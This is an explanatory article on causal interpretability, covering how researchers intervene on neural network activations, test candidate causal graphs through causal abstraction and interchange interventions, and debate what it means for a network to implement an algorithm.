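# Recovering complete causal graphs that explain how neural networks generalise

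## What is causal interpretability, and how does it differ from other ways of studying a network?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure automatically adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The people who train a network usually cannot tell how it arrives at a given output, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In causal interpretability, the experimental branch of the field, researchers change something inside a network while it runs and measure the effect on the output.

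Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) surveyed this work in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* and gave it the explicit goal of recovering the algorithm that a network runs. They consider an algorithm "essentially equivalent to a complete causal graph explaining how a model will generalize". A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for computing each variable from those that point to it. A model generalises when it handles inputs that were absent from its training examples. Mueller and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the survey in *Computational Linguistics*, with a narrower focus on language.

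An example from the survey shows why a causal graph might bear on generalisation. Suppose a language model, a network that continues text, refuses a user's request. In one candidate graph, the request affects an internal variable for toxicity, which produces the refusal. In a rival graph, the internal variable instead tracks whether the request mentions particular demographic groups. If toxic requests usually mention such groups, the two graphs fit the same data about equally well. But given a harmless question about the history of a minority, the model will answer if the toxicity graph is right and refuse if the group-mention graph is right. Knowing which graph is right therefore helps predict how the model will behave on untested inputs.

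An input is in-distribution if it resembles a reference set of data and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. The reference set may be the model's training data or the much smaller collection of prompts that researchers used to find a mechanism. A paragraph of French can be ordinary relative to the training data but out-of-distribution for a graph that researchers worked out from short English sentences.

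### The parts of a network and its computation graph

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which usually has two submodules. An attention block uses attention heads to move information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream, which carries them to later layers. The network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

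The numbers a network computes between its input and output are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single entry in a vector of activations. A vector with *n* entries is a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space, and one can measure it along any line through that space, including the axes. Such a line is called a direction, and the vector's value along it is a weighted sum of neurons, *d* = α·*a*₁ + β·*a*₂ + … + *b*. For example, if two neurons have activations 3 and 1, with α = 0.6, β = 0.8 and *b* = 0, then *d* = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Several directions together span a subspace.

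A neural network computes each activation from earlier ones by fixed arithmetic, so it is already a causal graph, which researchers call the computation graph. Its variables are the neurons or other components, its arrows follow the flow of data, and its rules come from the weights. This graph is complete in the sense that anyone who has it can compute the network's output for any input.

Yet few people would say that a copy of the weights explains anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field's position as strange, because researchers know the implementation exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can set any activation to any value, but still do not understand the system. Similarly, a biologist could know every reaction in every cell of a body without understanding the body. In their view,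 researchers still need a compressed description that people can use. For example, one equation and a starting point can replace an endless list of an idealised pendulum's positions, and can also give positions that nobody has recorded. Shortness alone is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but does not help anyone understand the contents.

The aim is a graph that is much smaller than the computation graph, that a person can follow, and that is still correct. Leaving out a neuron makes the graph easier to read but risks making it wrong about inputs on which that neuron matters. Since such a graph omits neurons, "complete" must mean something other than including every neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for a continuous causal chain from input to output without unexplained gaps, while Mueller and colleagues call a recovered subgraph complete if it captures all the relevant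 components. A graph could meet the first standard and fail the second, for instance by tracing one unbroken path to the output while missing a parallel path that contributes just as much.

### Choosing a mediator

The mediators in a causal graph are the internal variables through which the input affects the output. Much of the survey discusses what to choose as mediators in a neural network, because the computation graph can be divided in many ways.

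Whole layers are the coarsest choice of unit. There are few enough that even slow methods can test them all, but each layer carries many kinds of information at once, so finding that a behaviour depends on layer 12 explains little about how the behaviour arises. Neurons are finer and can still be listed, but they are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, so no single label fits it. Grouping neurons does not solve this, and a layer of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, which is more than 10³⁰ for a hundred neurons. Attention heads are fewer than neurons and often handle recognisable relations between words, but they too are almost always polysemantic.

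Many researchers therefore look for directions. They are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, provided that only a few concepts are active at a time. Directions tend to be easier to label than neurons. But there are infinitely many of them, so a researcher needs an optimisation procedure to find the useful ones. The weights α and β in the formula above are then additions to the network, and fitting them can introduce errors. Some concepts also don't correspond to a single direction. For example, researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace.

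Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues judged in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that causal methods had not yet produced canonical mediators, meaning a standard set of units for dividing up a network. Anyone who proposes a causal graph for a network therefore makes two claims, one about the variables and one about the arrows that join them.

### The indirect effect

An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Researchers usually measure its effect using causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed to study treatments. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig and colleagues (2020) illustrate the method with a drug that acts on the patient directly and also affects whether the patient takes aspirin, which has its own effects. The part of the drug's effect that occurs through the aspirin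 is its indirect effect, and the aspirin is the mediator. Vig and colleagues then apply the same analysis to networks, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect of a mediator *z* as

IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

Here *x* is the input, *m* is a measure of the output, *z*₁ is the value *z* takes when the network processes *x* without intervention, and *z*₂ is a different value that the researcher sets. The notation "do" means that the researcher has set the value. This leaves everything upstream of *z* unchanged, while the network computes everything downstream using the new value.

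Vig and colleagues studied gender bias by comparing the probabilities of two continuations of prompts such as "The nurse said that". Suppose the continuations are "she" and "he", and let *m* be the probability of "she" minus the probability of "he". In an example with invented numbers, a normal run gives "she" probability 0.60 and "he" 0.20, so *m* is 0.40, and a certain neuron has the value 2.0. When the prompt is "The man said that", the same neuron has the value 0.5. The researcher then reruns the nurse prompt with the neuron set to 0.5. The probabilities become 0.50 and 0.28, so *m* falls to 0.22, and the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18.

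To judge whether 0.18 is large, we can compare it with the total effect of changing the whole prompt. If the man prompt gives "she" 0.05 and "he" 0.75, then *m* is −0.70 and the total effect is 1.10, so the change through this one neuron is about 16 per cent of the total. Changing the prompt while holding the neuron at 2.0 gives the direct effect. The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) describes this swap of "nurse" for "man" and reports that, in the actual experiments, the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network and some components strengthened or suppressed the effects of others.

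The number depends on where *z*₂ comes from. Researchers take it from another input, use the neuron's average over many inputs, or set it to zero. The neuron may never be zero in practice, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that such perturbations can push a model into unusual behaviour from which researchers can learn little about its normal operation. Taking *z*₂ from another input has a different limitation. If researchers insert activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and the answer switches from "Paris" to "Rome", they have located whatever differs between the two prompts. They learn nothing about what the prompts share, such as which parts of the network make the answer a city at all.

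A harder problem is that components interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the definitions of mediation analysis to show that the indirect effect measured in this way includes interaction effects as well as the effect that passes through the component. Suppose two mediators *a* and *b* each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is *a* + *b* + 2*ab*. With input 1, the output is 4. Setting *a* to 0 lowers the output to 1, so the indirect effect of *a* is 3, and by symmetry so is that of *b*. These effects add up to 6, but changing the input from 1 to 0 changes the output by only 4, because both effects include the 2*ab* term. The measured effect also depends on the starting input, since setting *a* to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output by only 1.

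Testing mediators one at a time can also miss ones that matter. If the output is the larger of *a* and *b*, then with input 1 each mediator has an indirect effect of zero, because the other keeps the output at 1. Mueller and colleagues note that this happens in real transformers, where other attention heads can compensate when a researcher disables one. A list of indirect effects is therefore not enough to give a causal graph, which must also include the rules by which variables combine. Researchers have built on the single intervention with interchange interventions, which test a proposed graph, and circuit discovery, which searches for one.

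### Probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

Researchers also study networks with several widely used tools that don't involve intervention. These tools take less work and can all supply variables for a causal graph, but none of them measures causal influence.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. To probe for sentiment, a researcher might collect the activations of layer 12 on texts labelled "positive" or "negative" and fit a linear classifier to them. If the classifier reaches 92 per cent accuracy on new texts, layer 12 contains information about sentiment that an outside program can extract. But the network may not use that information. A layer can encode sentiment only because sentiment correlates with something else that the network does use. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, also recall that many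 early probing methods, when experiments were poorly designed, appeared to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. And a probe can only find a concept that someone has labelled. Researchers first expected a network trained on the board game Othello to represent squares as black or white. Later work found that it represents whether a piece belongs to the current player or the opponent, so its representation of each colour switches every turn.

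Probes can still be useful. Sharkey and colleagues say that a signal that is only correlated may be enough for some purposes, as long as the correlation holds on the inputs where someone will rely on it. They also recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then test.

Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an input matter to the output. Usually, a researcher computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel or word, which is how fast the output changes when that pixel or word changes very slightly, and marks those with large gradients as important. The map describes only one input and its immediate neighbourhood, and it can mislead even about that input. For example, if the output equals the input *x* up to a ceiling of 1, and *x* is 3, the gradient is zero, even though setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Some saliency methods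 also fail a basic check, because their maps hardly change when a researcher replaces the network's weights with random numbers.

Experts disagree about how to classify these methods. Sharkey and colleagues treat attribution, the family that includes saliency maps, as a route to causal explanations, while Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class it as associational. They differ partly because Sharkey and colleagues include techniques that delete or replace parts of a network, which are clearly interventions. For gradients alone, Mueller and colleagues give the more careful description. A gradient locally approximates the effect of intervening on a component, but does not establish that the output depends on that component. Gradient methods also take much less computation, because they need a small fixed number of runs however many components the network has, whereas intervening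 on every component separately takes one run for each.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding directions without naming a concept in advance. It is a second, small network that a researcher trains on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector *a* into a much longer list of numbers, the latents, and its decoder tries to rebuild *a* from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents:

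‖*a* − decoder(encoder(*a*))‖² + λ‖encoder(*a*)‖₁

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. When training goes well, only a few latents are active on any input, and a person can often label a latent by reading the texts that activate it.

This formula doesn't refer to the original network's behaviour. An SAE describes patterns in activations, and many different sets of latents can give the formula a low value. The latents also depend on the training data. According to work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, SAEs trained on chat transcripts have good latents for the refusal of harmful requests, but SAEs trained on general text mostly lack them. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a graph whose variables are latents leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. When researchers at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE of 16 million latents,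 the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers can still intervene on individual latents to learn which of them affect a behaviour, and Mueller and colleagues recommend combining SAEs with such interventions when nobody has a firm hypothesis to test.

### Which evidence supports which claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a model that refuses some prompts and complies with others, including some jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training).

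| Rung | Question about refusal | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting these activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will extend to new jailbreaks |
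| Counterfactual | On one particular prompt where a jailbreak worked, which change to the activations would have led to refusal? | On that run, the change would have led to refusal | The same change works on other prompts |

Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of a set of prompts, but 90 per cent of those on which a certain direction is strongly active. This association does not show that the direction causes refusals, because an earlier layer might represent some other concept, such as weapons, that separately activates the direction and triggers the refusal. Researchers can test whether the direction has an effect by setting it to zero on all prompts. If refusals drop to 5 per cent, the direction affects refusal, but if the model still refuses 30 per cent, the direction was only correlated with it.

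Even then, the experiment does not show that the direction is the only one that could produce the effect. Joshi and colleagues stress that a set of components can be sufficient to shift a behaviour without being necessary, because other pathways could shift it just as well. They recommend testing for both, by inserting activations that should restore the behaviour and by removing those that should be necessary for it.

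The boundary between intervention and counterfactual is less settled. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have produced had layer 5 held the activations it has on "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's three-step method for counterfactuals first infers from the actual run all the background conditions that led to "Paris", then changes layer 5, then computes the outcome with the background conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that replacing activations performs only the middle step, and that many counterfactual claims in the literature are therefore claims about interventions. Mueller and colleagues call the same experiments "counterfactual interventions".

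That usage is partly justified. In medicine the first step is hard because nobody can observe everything about a patient or rerun the patient's life. A network is a deterministic function, so a researcher who knows the weights and the prompt knows all the background conditions, as long as no tokens are randomly sampled. Rerunning the prompt with different layer 5 activations then seems to show directly what would have happened in that run. The objection of Joshi and colleagues is stronger for variables that a researcher has posited, such as honesty or location. To work out what would have happened if the model had represented a different location, a researcher must know which activations make up "location" and which to hold fixed while changing it, and the computation graph doesn't specify either. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when replacing activations amounts to a true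 counterfactual.

A survey of 50 papers compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their methods support, often because they used verbs like "encodes" or referred to "the circuit" for a behaviour. The figure is rough because the sample was not systematic, language models did the annotation under human oversight, and verbs that sound causal may just be a habit of the field. It still suggests that a paper's wording is a poor guide to which rung of the causal ladder its evidence reaches.

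Mueller and colleagues' goal is demanding by the standard of this ladder, because a causal graph and its rules imply an answer to every question about its variables on all three rungs. For the graph to explain generalisation, those answers must also be right for inputs outside the set used to produce it.

### From reading weights to intervening

Researchers tried to explain how neural networks work long before they ran causal experiments on them. In 1986 Rumelhart and co-workers published the backpropagation algorithm, which made it practical to train networks with several layers. They inspected every weight and activation of their small networks to see whether the learned solution matched human intuition about the task. Mueller and colleagues regard this as arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability. Through the 1990s researchers extracted rules and decision trees from networks,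 often after pruning connections, until networks grew too large for the rules to be readable. Visualisation became the main approach in the 2000s. After 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet made large shared networks the norm, fast correlational methods such as saliency maps spread, and many probing studies followed the arrival of transformers in 2017. Around the same time a few groups began to manipulate activations directly, forcing neurons on or off in image generators and translation systems. Vig and colleagues generalised this practice in 2020 by computing a causal score for each neuron and attention head, just as language models were becoming so large that scoring every component took a lot of computation.

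### What "mechanistic" means

Much of this research is called mechanistic interpretability, which causes confusion because "mechanistic" is used in two senses. Mueller and colleagues write that in the literature on causality, a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect. Much of the interpretability field uses the word more loosely, for any attempt to reverse-engineer a network to understand how and why it behaves as it does. Disabling attention heads one at a time and tracing the consequences is mechanistic in both senses, whereas training an SAE and labelling its latents is mechanistic only in the looser sense, because it doesn't show that the latents cause anything.

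Saphra and Wiegreffe trace how the looser sense arose. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020 to distinguish the analysis of weights and circuits from saliency maps. An explicit definition followed in 2021, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. It didn't restrict the methods used, and many authors began applying the term to any inspection of a network's internals. Others use it for the work of a particular community, whatever its methods.

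The strictest definition Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss requires a complete causal pathway from input to output. They attribute it to Mueller and colleagues, among others, and observed in 2024 that the field had not widely adopted it. They show how much it would exclude with the example of induction heads, which are among the best-known findings about transformers. Given the text "ABABA", these attention heads attend to the token that came after an earlier "A", which helps the model predict "B". Under the strict definition, a full explanation would also have to cover how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern, and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict another.

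In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. Like the causal definition, this requires more than a regularity. It also allows mechanisms to contain other mechanisms. For example, the firing of a nerve cell is a simple step in an explanation of behaviour, and the opening and closing of ion channels explains that step, but neither level is the real one. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume a network has one true decomposition, and should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

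Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more committed to a single correct explanation. They hold that a network which generalises contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. They do not consider matching the outputs enough. When SAEs of different sizes split one concept into several finer ones, this is a problem for a researcher who expects a unique answer, but for Williams and colleagues the coarse and fine versions may both be good, for different uses. Mueller and colleagues wrote of "a" complete causal graph, and they hold that the best mediator depends on the goal of the study.

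## Can any algorithm be written as a causal graph?

In 2024, Mueller and colleagues set a goal that treats an algorithm and a complete causal graph as nearly the same thing, which makes sense only if every algorithm has such a graph. In their 2026 revision, they equate an algorithm with a "task-specific causal graph" that explains how a model performs a given task, and they drop completeness and generalisation from the definition. They also require causal graphs to be acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Many ordinary algorithms repeat steps or accept inputs of any length, so it isn't obvious that they can be written as such graphs.

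### The definition of a causal model

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, represent an algorithm as a deterministic causal model. Its input nodes hold the parts of the input, its output nodes hold the result, and its inner nodes hold intermediate values. If *f* is the rule of an inner or output node *X*, and the parents of *X* are the nodes with arrows into it, then

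value of *X* = *f*(values of the parents of *X*)

The nodes of an acyclic graph can always be listed so that each comes after its parents. Running the model means setting the input nodes to the input and then applying the rules in that order. Intervening on a node replaces its rule with a constant.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model by its variables, their possible values and their rules, and derives the arrows from the rules. There is an arrow from *Y* to *X* if, for some fixed setting of the other variables, changing *Y* can change the result of *X*'s rule. The rule *X* = 0·*Y* + *Z* therefore gives no arrow from *Y*, even though *Y* appears in it. The arrows alone don't fully specify the model, since two arrows into a node could stand for a sum or a product.

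### Two ways to add three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of a network that adds three one-digit numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. One possible graph stores *S* = *a* + *b* in an inner node and outputs *S* + *c*. Another stores *T* = *b* + *c* and outputs *a* + *T*. Both graphs give the same output for every input, such as 6 for (1, 2, 3).

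The two graphs respond differently to an interchange intervention, which runs the model on one input, the base, but sets an inner node to the value it takes on another input, the source. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). In the first graph, *S* becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. In the second, *T* becomes 5 + 7 = 12 and the output is 1 + 12 = 13. The graphs compute the same function, so ordinary inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them, but this framework treats them as different algorithms because they respond differently to intervention.

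Some sources do not distinguish the two graphs. Geiger, Lu and colleagues, who were illustrating only the first graph, used (4, 5, 6), for which both graphs output 12. For a base (*a*, *b*, *c*) and a source (*a*′, *b*′, *c*′), the first graph outputs *a*′ + *b*′ + *c* and the second outputs *a* + *b*′ + *c*′, so the outputs are equal whenever *a*′ − *a* = *c*′ − *c*. With random digits this happens for 6.7 per cent of base–source pairs, so a few random pairs are almost certain to distinguish the graphs.

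### From programs to graphs

Chater and Oaksford argued in *Programs as Causal Models* (2013) that programs have a causal structure that supports counterfactuals. Icard made this precise in *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017) using Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape and can run any program. Icard treats the tape as a list of variables, each holding a natural number. An intervention adds instructions at the start of the program that set certain variables to chosen values, and a check before every later instruction that prevents the program from overwriting them. The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first can change the final value of the second while all other variables are held fixed.

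This definition applies to any program, so every program has a causal graph. Conversely, Icard proves that any graph whose arrows a computer could list one by one is the graph of some program.

A search through pairs of interventions will eventually find any arrow that exists in an algorithm's causal graph, but no procedure can confirm in every case that an arrow is absent. Icard proves this using programs that compute a function of one variable and write the result to another. There is an arrow between the two variables unless the function is constant, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it is. For a neural network on a digital computer, the search would end in principle because each activation has finitely many possible values, but it could take far too long to be useful.

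A program's graph also need not behave like a system of equations. In Icard's example, two neighbours, Bea and Cam, each want to help Alf when he is in trouble, unless the other is already going. The program first checks whether each neighbour is going, then records who intends to go, then sends them. If we set "Alf is in trouble" to true, each neighbour finds that the other is not already going, and both go. If we also set "Bea goes" to true from the start, Cam stays at home. A system of equations could not give both results. If setting Alf's trouble to true leads to both neighbours going, then also setting Bea's going to true must still lead to Cam going, because the same solution satisfies the equations.

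The program breaks this rule because the variable for Bea changes during the run, from false when Cam looks to true at the end. Its graph also contains a cycle, in which Bea's going affects Cam's intention, then Cam's going, then Bea's intention, and then Bea's going again. Using separate variables for Bea at the start and Bea at the end fixes both problems. The same fix works for any program, because a computer's state at each step depends only on its state at the step before, but the graph then needs a copy of every variable for every step.

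Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) cite this correspondence between programs and causal models in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They add that anyone who explains a system by a computation has already chosen, at least implicitly, a set of variables and a way of intervening on them. The natural variables for a Turing machine are the cells of its tape, but choosing variables for a neural network raises the problem of mediators again.

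### Branches, loops and inputs of any length

A causal graph can represent a branch, where a condition determines what a program does next, as a variable that selects between the options. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues start from a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂. One hidden neuron computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, each replacing a negative result with zero, and a third computes *x*₁ + *x*₂. The output is half their total. For 5 and 3, the neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The simplified graph has one inner variable *Y*, which is 1 if *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and 0 otherwise, and outputs *Y*·*x*₁ + (1 − *Y*)·*x*₂. Setting *Y* to 0 on the same input changes the output to 3. The graph has arrows from both numbers to the output, but only one number is passed on for any given input, and the reader has to check the rule to see which.

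Loops need a larger graph, because a researcher can unroll a loop only by giving each pass its own variables. Recursion can be treated the same way, with new variables for each call. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues unroll bubble sort, which goes through a list comparing neighbouring elements, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass changes nothing. The list (3, 2, 1) becomes (2, 1, 3) on the first pass and (1, 2, 3) on the second, and the third pass changes nothing. This takes six comparisons, whereas a sorted list of three takes one pass of two comparisons. A list of ten in reverse order takes ninety comparisons.

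To cover lists of every length, their graph has infinitely many variables, and those that a given input doesn't use take a special blank value. One can still write the graph down because the same rules apply at every position and on every pass. Even if a researcher correctly recovers the graph that a network uses for lists of three elements, that graph has no variables for a fourth. To justify predictions about how the network generalises to longer lists, the researcher needs separate evidence that it keeps applying the same rules.

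Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues instead keep the cycle by extending the theory to cyclic models, in which the variables take whatever values satisfy all the rules at once. They drop the variables for individual comparisons and merge all the values a list position takes over time into one variable. The merged variables depend on each other in both directions, because together they must describe a valid run. Keeping only each position's final value gives a model that maps unsorted lists directly to sorted ones. This model is much smaller, but it no longer distinguishes bubble sort from any other correct sorting method.

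Cyclic models may also have no solution, or several. Suppose *X* is 6 if *Y* is true and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is true if *X* is at most 5. If *Y* is true, then *X* is 6, so *Y* must be false. If *Y* is false, then *X* is 0, so *Y* must be true. If *Y* is instead true when *X* is above 5, there are two solutions, and the rules do not determine which one occurs. Interchange interventions need inputs, outputs and a single result, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define them only for acyclic models. Sutter and colleagues leave cyclic models to future work, and *Parasite Features* (2026) still represents networks as acyclic graphs.

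This matters little for a single pass through a transformer, because the computation graph of that pass is acyclic. A longer prompt makes the graph wider but adds no layers. An algorithm that needs more successive steps than the layers can perform has to continue over several generated tokens.

### Computation spread over generated tokens

When a language model writes an answer, each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. The graph of the whole answer therefore contains one copy of the network per token, and its size depends on when the model stops. If the model samples tokens at random, the graph is no longer deterministic.

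Icard's treatment of random programs suggests a way to handle the sampling, although Icard does not discuss language models. The program reads its random choices from a second tape, so fixing the contents of that tape makes the run deterministic. In Icard's example, a tortoise starts one place ahead of a hare and moves one place per turn. On each turn the hare has a 1/4 chance of jumping between one and seven places, and otherwise stays still. In one run the hare moves 1, 0 and 3 places and catches the tortoise at place 4 on the third turn. To see what would have happened without the first jump, we put the hare back at 0 after turn one and keep the random choices of the next two turns. The hare then reaches only place 3. The run has no random choice for turn four, so we can give only a probability for what happens next. The tortoise moves to place 5, and the hare has a 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14 chance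 of jumping the two or more places needed to reach it.

Similarly, a researcher who records the random numbers used to sample an answer can change an activation at the tenth token and find the one answer the model would have given with the same numbers. Without the record, the experiment gives only a distribution of answers. In both cases the graph for even a short answer is many times larger than the graph for one token, but most of the experiments described so far measured the effect on only the next token.

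### Interventions that edit a rule

The interventions so far replace a rule with a constant. If a variable shares its storage with others, such as a direction in activation space whose neurons also belong to other directions, this can overwrite the others too. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore allow interventions that transform the old rule into a new one, which they call interventionals. One of their examples changes a single digit of a number. Setting the tens digit to 5, for instance, turns 372 into 352 and 418 into 458. A constant can't do this because the new value depends on the old one.

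Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count a transformation of rules as setting a variable only if it has two properties. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must override the first. Setting a digit has both properties, so the tens digit can be a variable in a causal graph even though the program stores only whole numbers. Reversing a true-or-false rule lacks the second property, because a second reversal restores the original rule instead of leaving it reversed.

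### Lookup tables

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that a graph with just two variables, an input and an output, can represent any behaviour. For adding three digits, the rule could be a table with 1,000 rows. This meets the definition of a causal model and always gives the right output. But the graph has no inner node for *S* or *T*, and the table has no row for the input (10, 2, 3). A table for adding *n* digits also needs 10ⁿ rows, whereas adding them directly takes only *n* − 1 additions.

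Whether such a table is an algorithm depends on how strictly one uses the word. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat "computational model" as a concept with clear examples but no sharp boundary, so their definition doesn't exclude tables. Mueller and colleagues focus instead on the quality of explanations, and consider an explanation good if it accounts for the most general effects with the fewest non-trivial causes. They add "non-trivial" to exclude treating the entire network as a single mediator.

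We shouldn't rule out lookup tables entirely, because a network can memorise its training examples, and a table then accurately describes what it does. For a network that computes the sum, the same table would leave out the intermediate steps. We need evidence from inside the network to tell which description is right, because the definition of a causal graph isn't enough.

Even a correct graph with inner nodes omits how the network stores its variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a model that receives two bits and outputs 1 if both are 1. Its two hidden variables hold the bits after a rotation of 20 degrees, so neither corresponds to a single bit. Undoing the rotation gives the same graph as for a model that stores the bits separately. The graph also describes one fixed set of weights and does not explain why training produced them. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, predicting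 how a system will behave after further training requires some account of how it learns.

### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers have debated what makes a physical system run one computation rather than another, and Geiger, Harding and Icard review their answers. In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed that the system's states must map onto the computation's states so that the transitions between them match. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is too easy to meet. If any mapping is allowed, one can pair the successive states of a rock with the successive states of a program, and the rock then counts as running the program. David Chalmers replied with a stricter condition. The computation's state must consist of several components, the physical system must have a part for each, and the parts must affect one another in the same pattern as the components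 do.

Other philosophers think computation requires more than causal structure, or something different from it. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", and Michael Rescorla argues that in many important cases a system implements a computation only if its states also represent the right things. Gualtiero Piccinini denies that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation.

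Geiger, Harding and Icard agree with Chalmers that implementing a computation depends on causal structure, and they use causal models to define how the system must correspond to the computation. On their account, a system implements a computation if one can recode the system's variables without losing information, then group the recoded variables so that interventions on the groups match interventions on the computation. Whether a system implements a given computation therefore depends on which recodings one allows.

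They show how much depends on this with two circuits that take two pairs of bits and check whether the bits are equal in both pairs or in neither. The first circuit computes *B*₁, whether the first pair is equal, and *B*₂, whether the second pair is equal, and then compares them. The second circuit computes *D*₁, which equals *B*₁, and *D*₂, the final answer, which it outputs. Nothing in the second circuit stores *B*₂, but comparing *D*₁ with *D*₂ recovers it, so one can recode the second circuit into the first. Setting *B*₁ to 0 is awkward in the second circuit, however, because one has to set *D*₁ to 0 and also give *D*₂ a new rule, which outputs 1 when the second pair is unequal.

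Even simple recodings can make it unclear which algorithm a network implements. Consider a network with a layer that stores *a*, *S* = *a* + *b* and *c*, and that outputs *S* + *c*. Since *T* = *S* − *a* + *c*, one can equally describe the layer as storing *a*, *T* and *c*. With the base and source used earlier, replacing *S* gives 12, and replacing *T* while keeping *a* and *c* gives 13. Each result is what the corresponding graph predicts, so on this account the network implements both graphs. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on recodings, almost any network counts as implementing any algorithm.

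Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the second circuit runs the first circuit's algorithm, because the recoding gives complete control over the circuit in terms of *B*₁ and *B*₂. Many people would deny this, an intuition the three trace to a view about good explanation. A true claim that a system implements an algorithm may explain little, and in their view it explains most when it helps predict what the system will do in new circumstances. Separating implementation from explanation in this way keeps the definition of implementation simple, but showing that a network implements a graph is then not enough to show that the graph explains how the network generalises.

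The two aims can favour different graphs. Suppose a network matches the first circuit except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. Strictly, it implements a different graph, with that exception written into one of the rules. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler graph may still be the better explanation, partly because simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction and only the simpler graph lets us call the exception an error.

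## How is a proposed causal graph tested against a network?

Researchers test a proposed causal graph, which they call a high-level model, by making the same change in the graph and in the network, then checking whether the two outputs agree. If the outputs agree for every such change, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that scientists have also used the theory of causal abstraction to study weather patterns and human brains.

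### Running one intervention on both sides

The Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that adds three numbers and has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. A researcher first proposes a high-level model, here the earlier graph that stores the sum of the first two numbers as *S*. The researcher then says where the network stores each variable, for example *S* in L3 and the third number in L1, with L2 unused. This assignment is called an alignment map (unrelated to aligning AI with human values).

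The researcher then runs an interchange intervention with (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the high-level model, *S* changes from 4 to 9, so the output changes from 9 to 14. In the network, the researcher replaces L3's activation in the base run with its activation from the source run and lets the computation finish. If the network outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 stores *S*. If it still outputs 9, the replacement had no effect on the output for this pair. An output of 12 would suggest that L3 stores *T*, the sum of the last two numbers, as in the rival graph.

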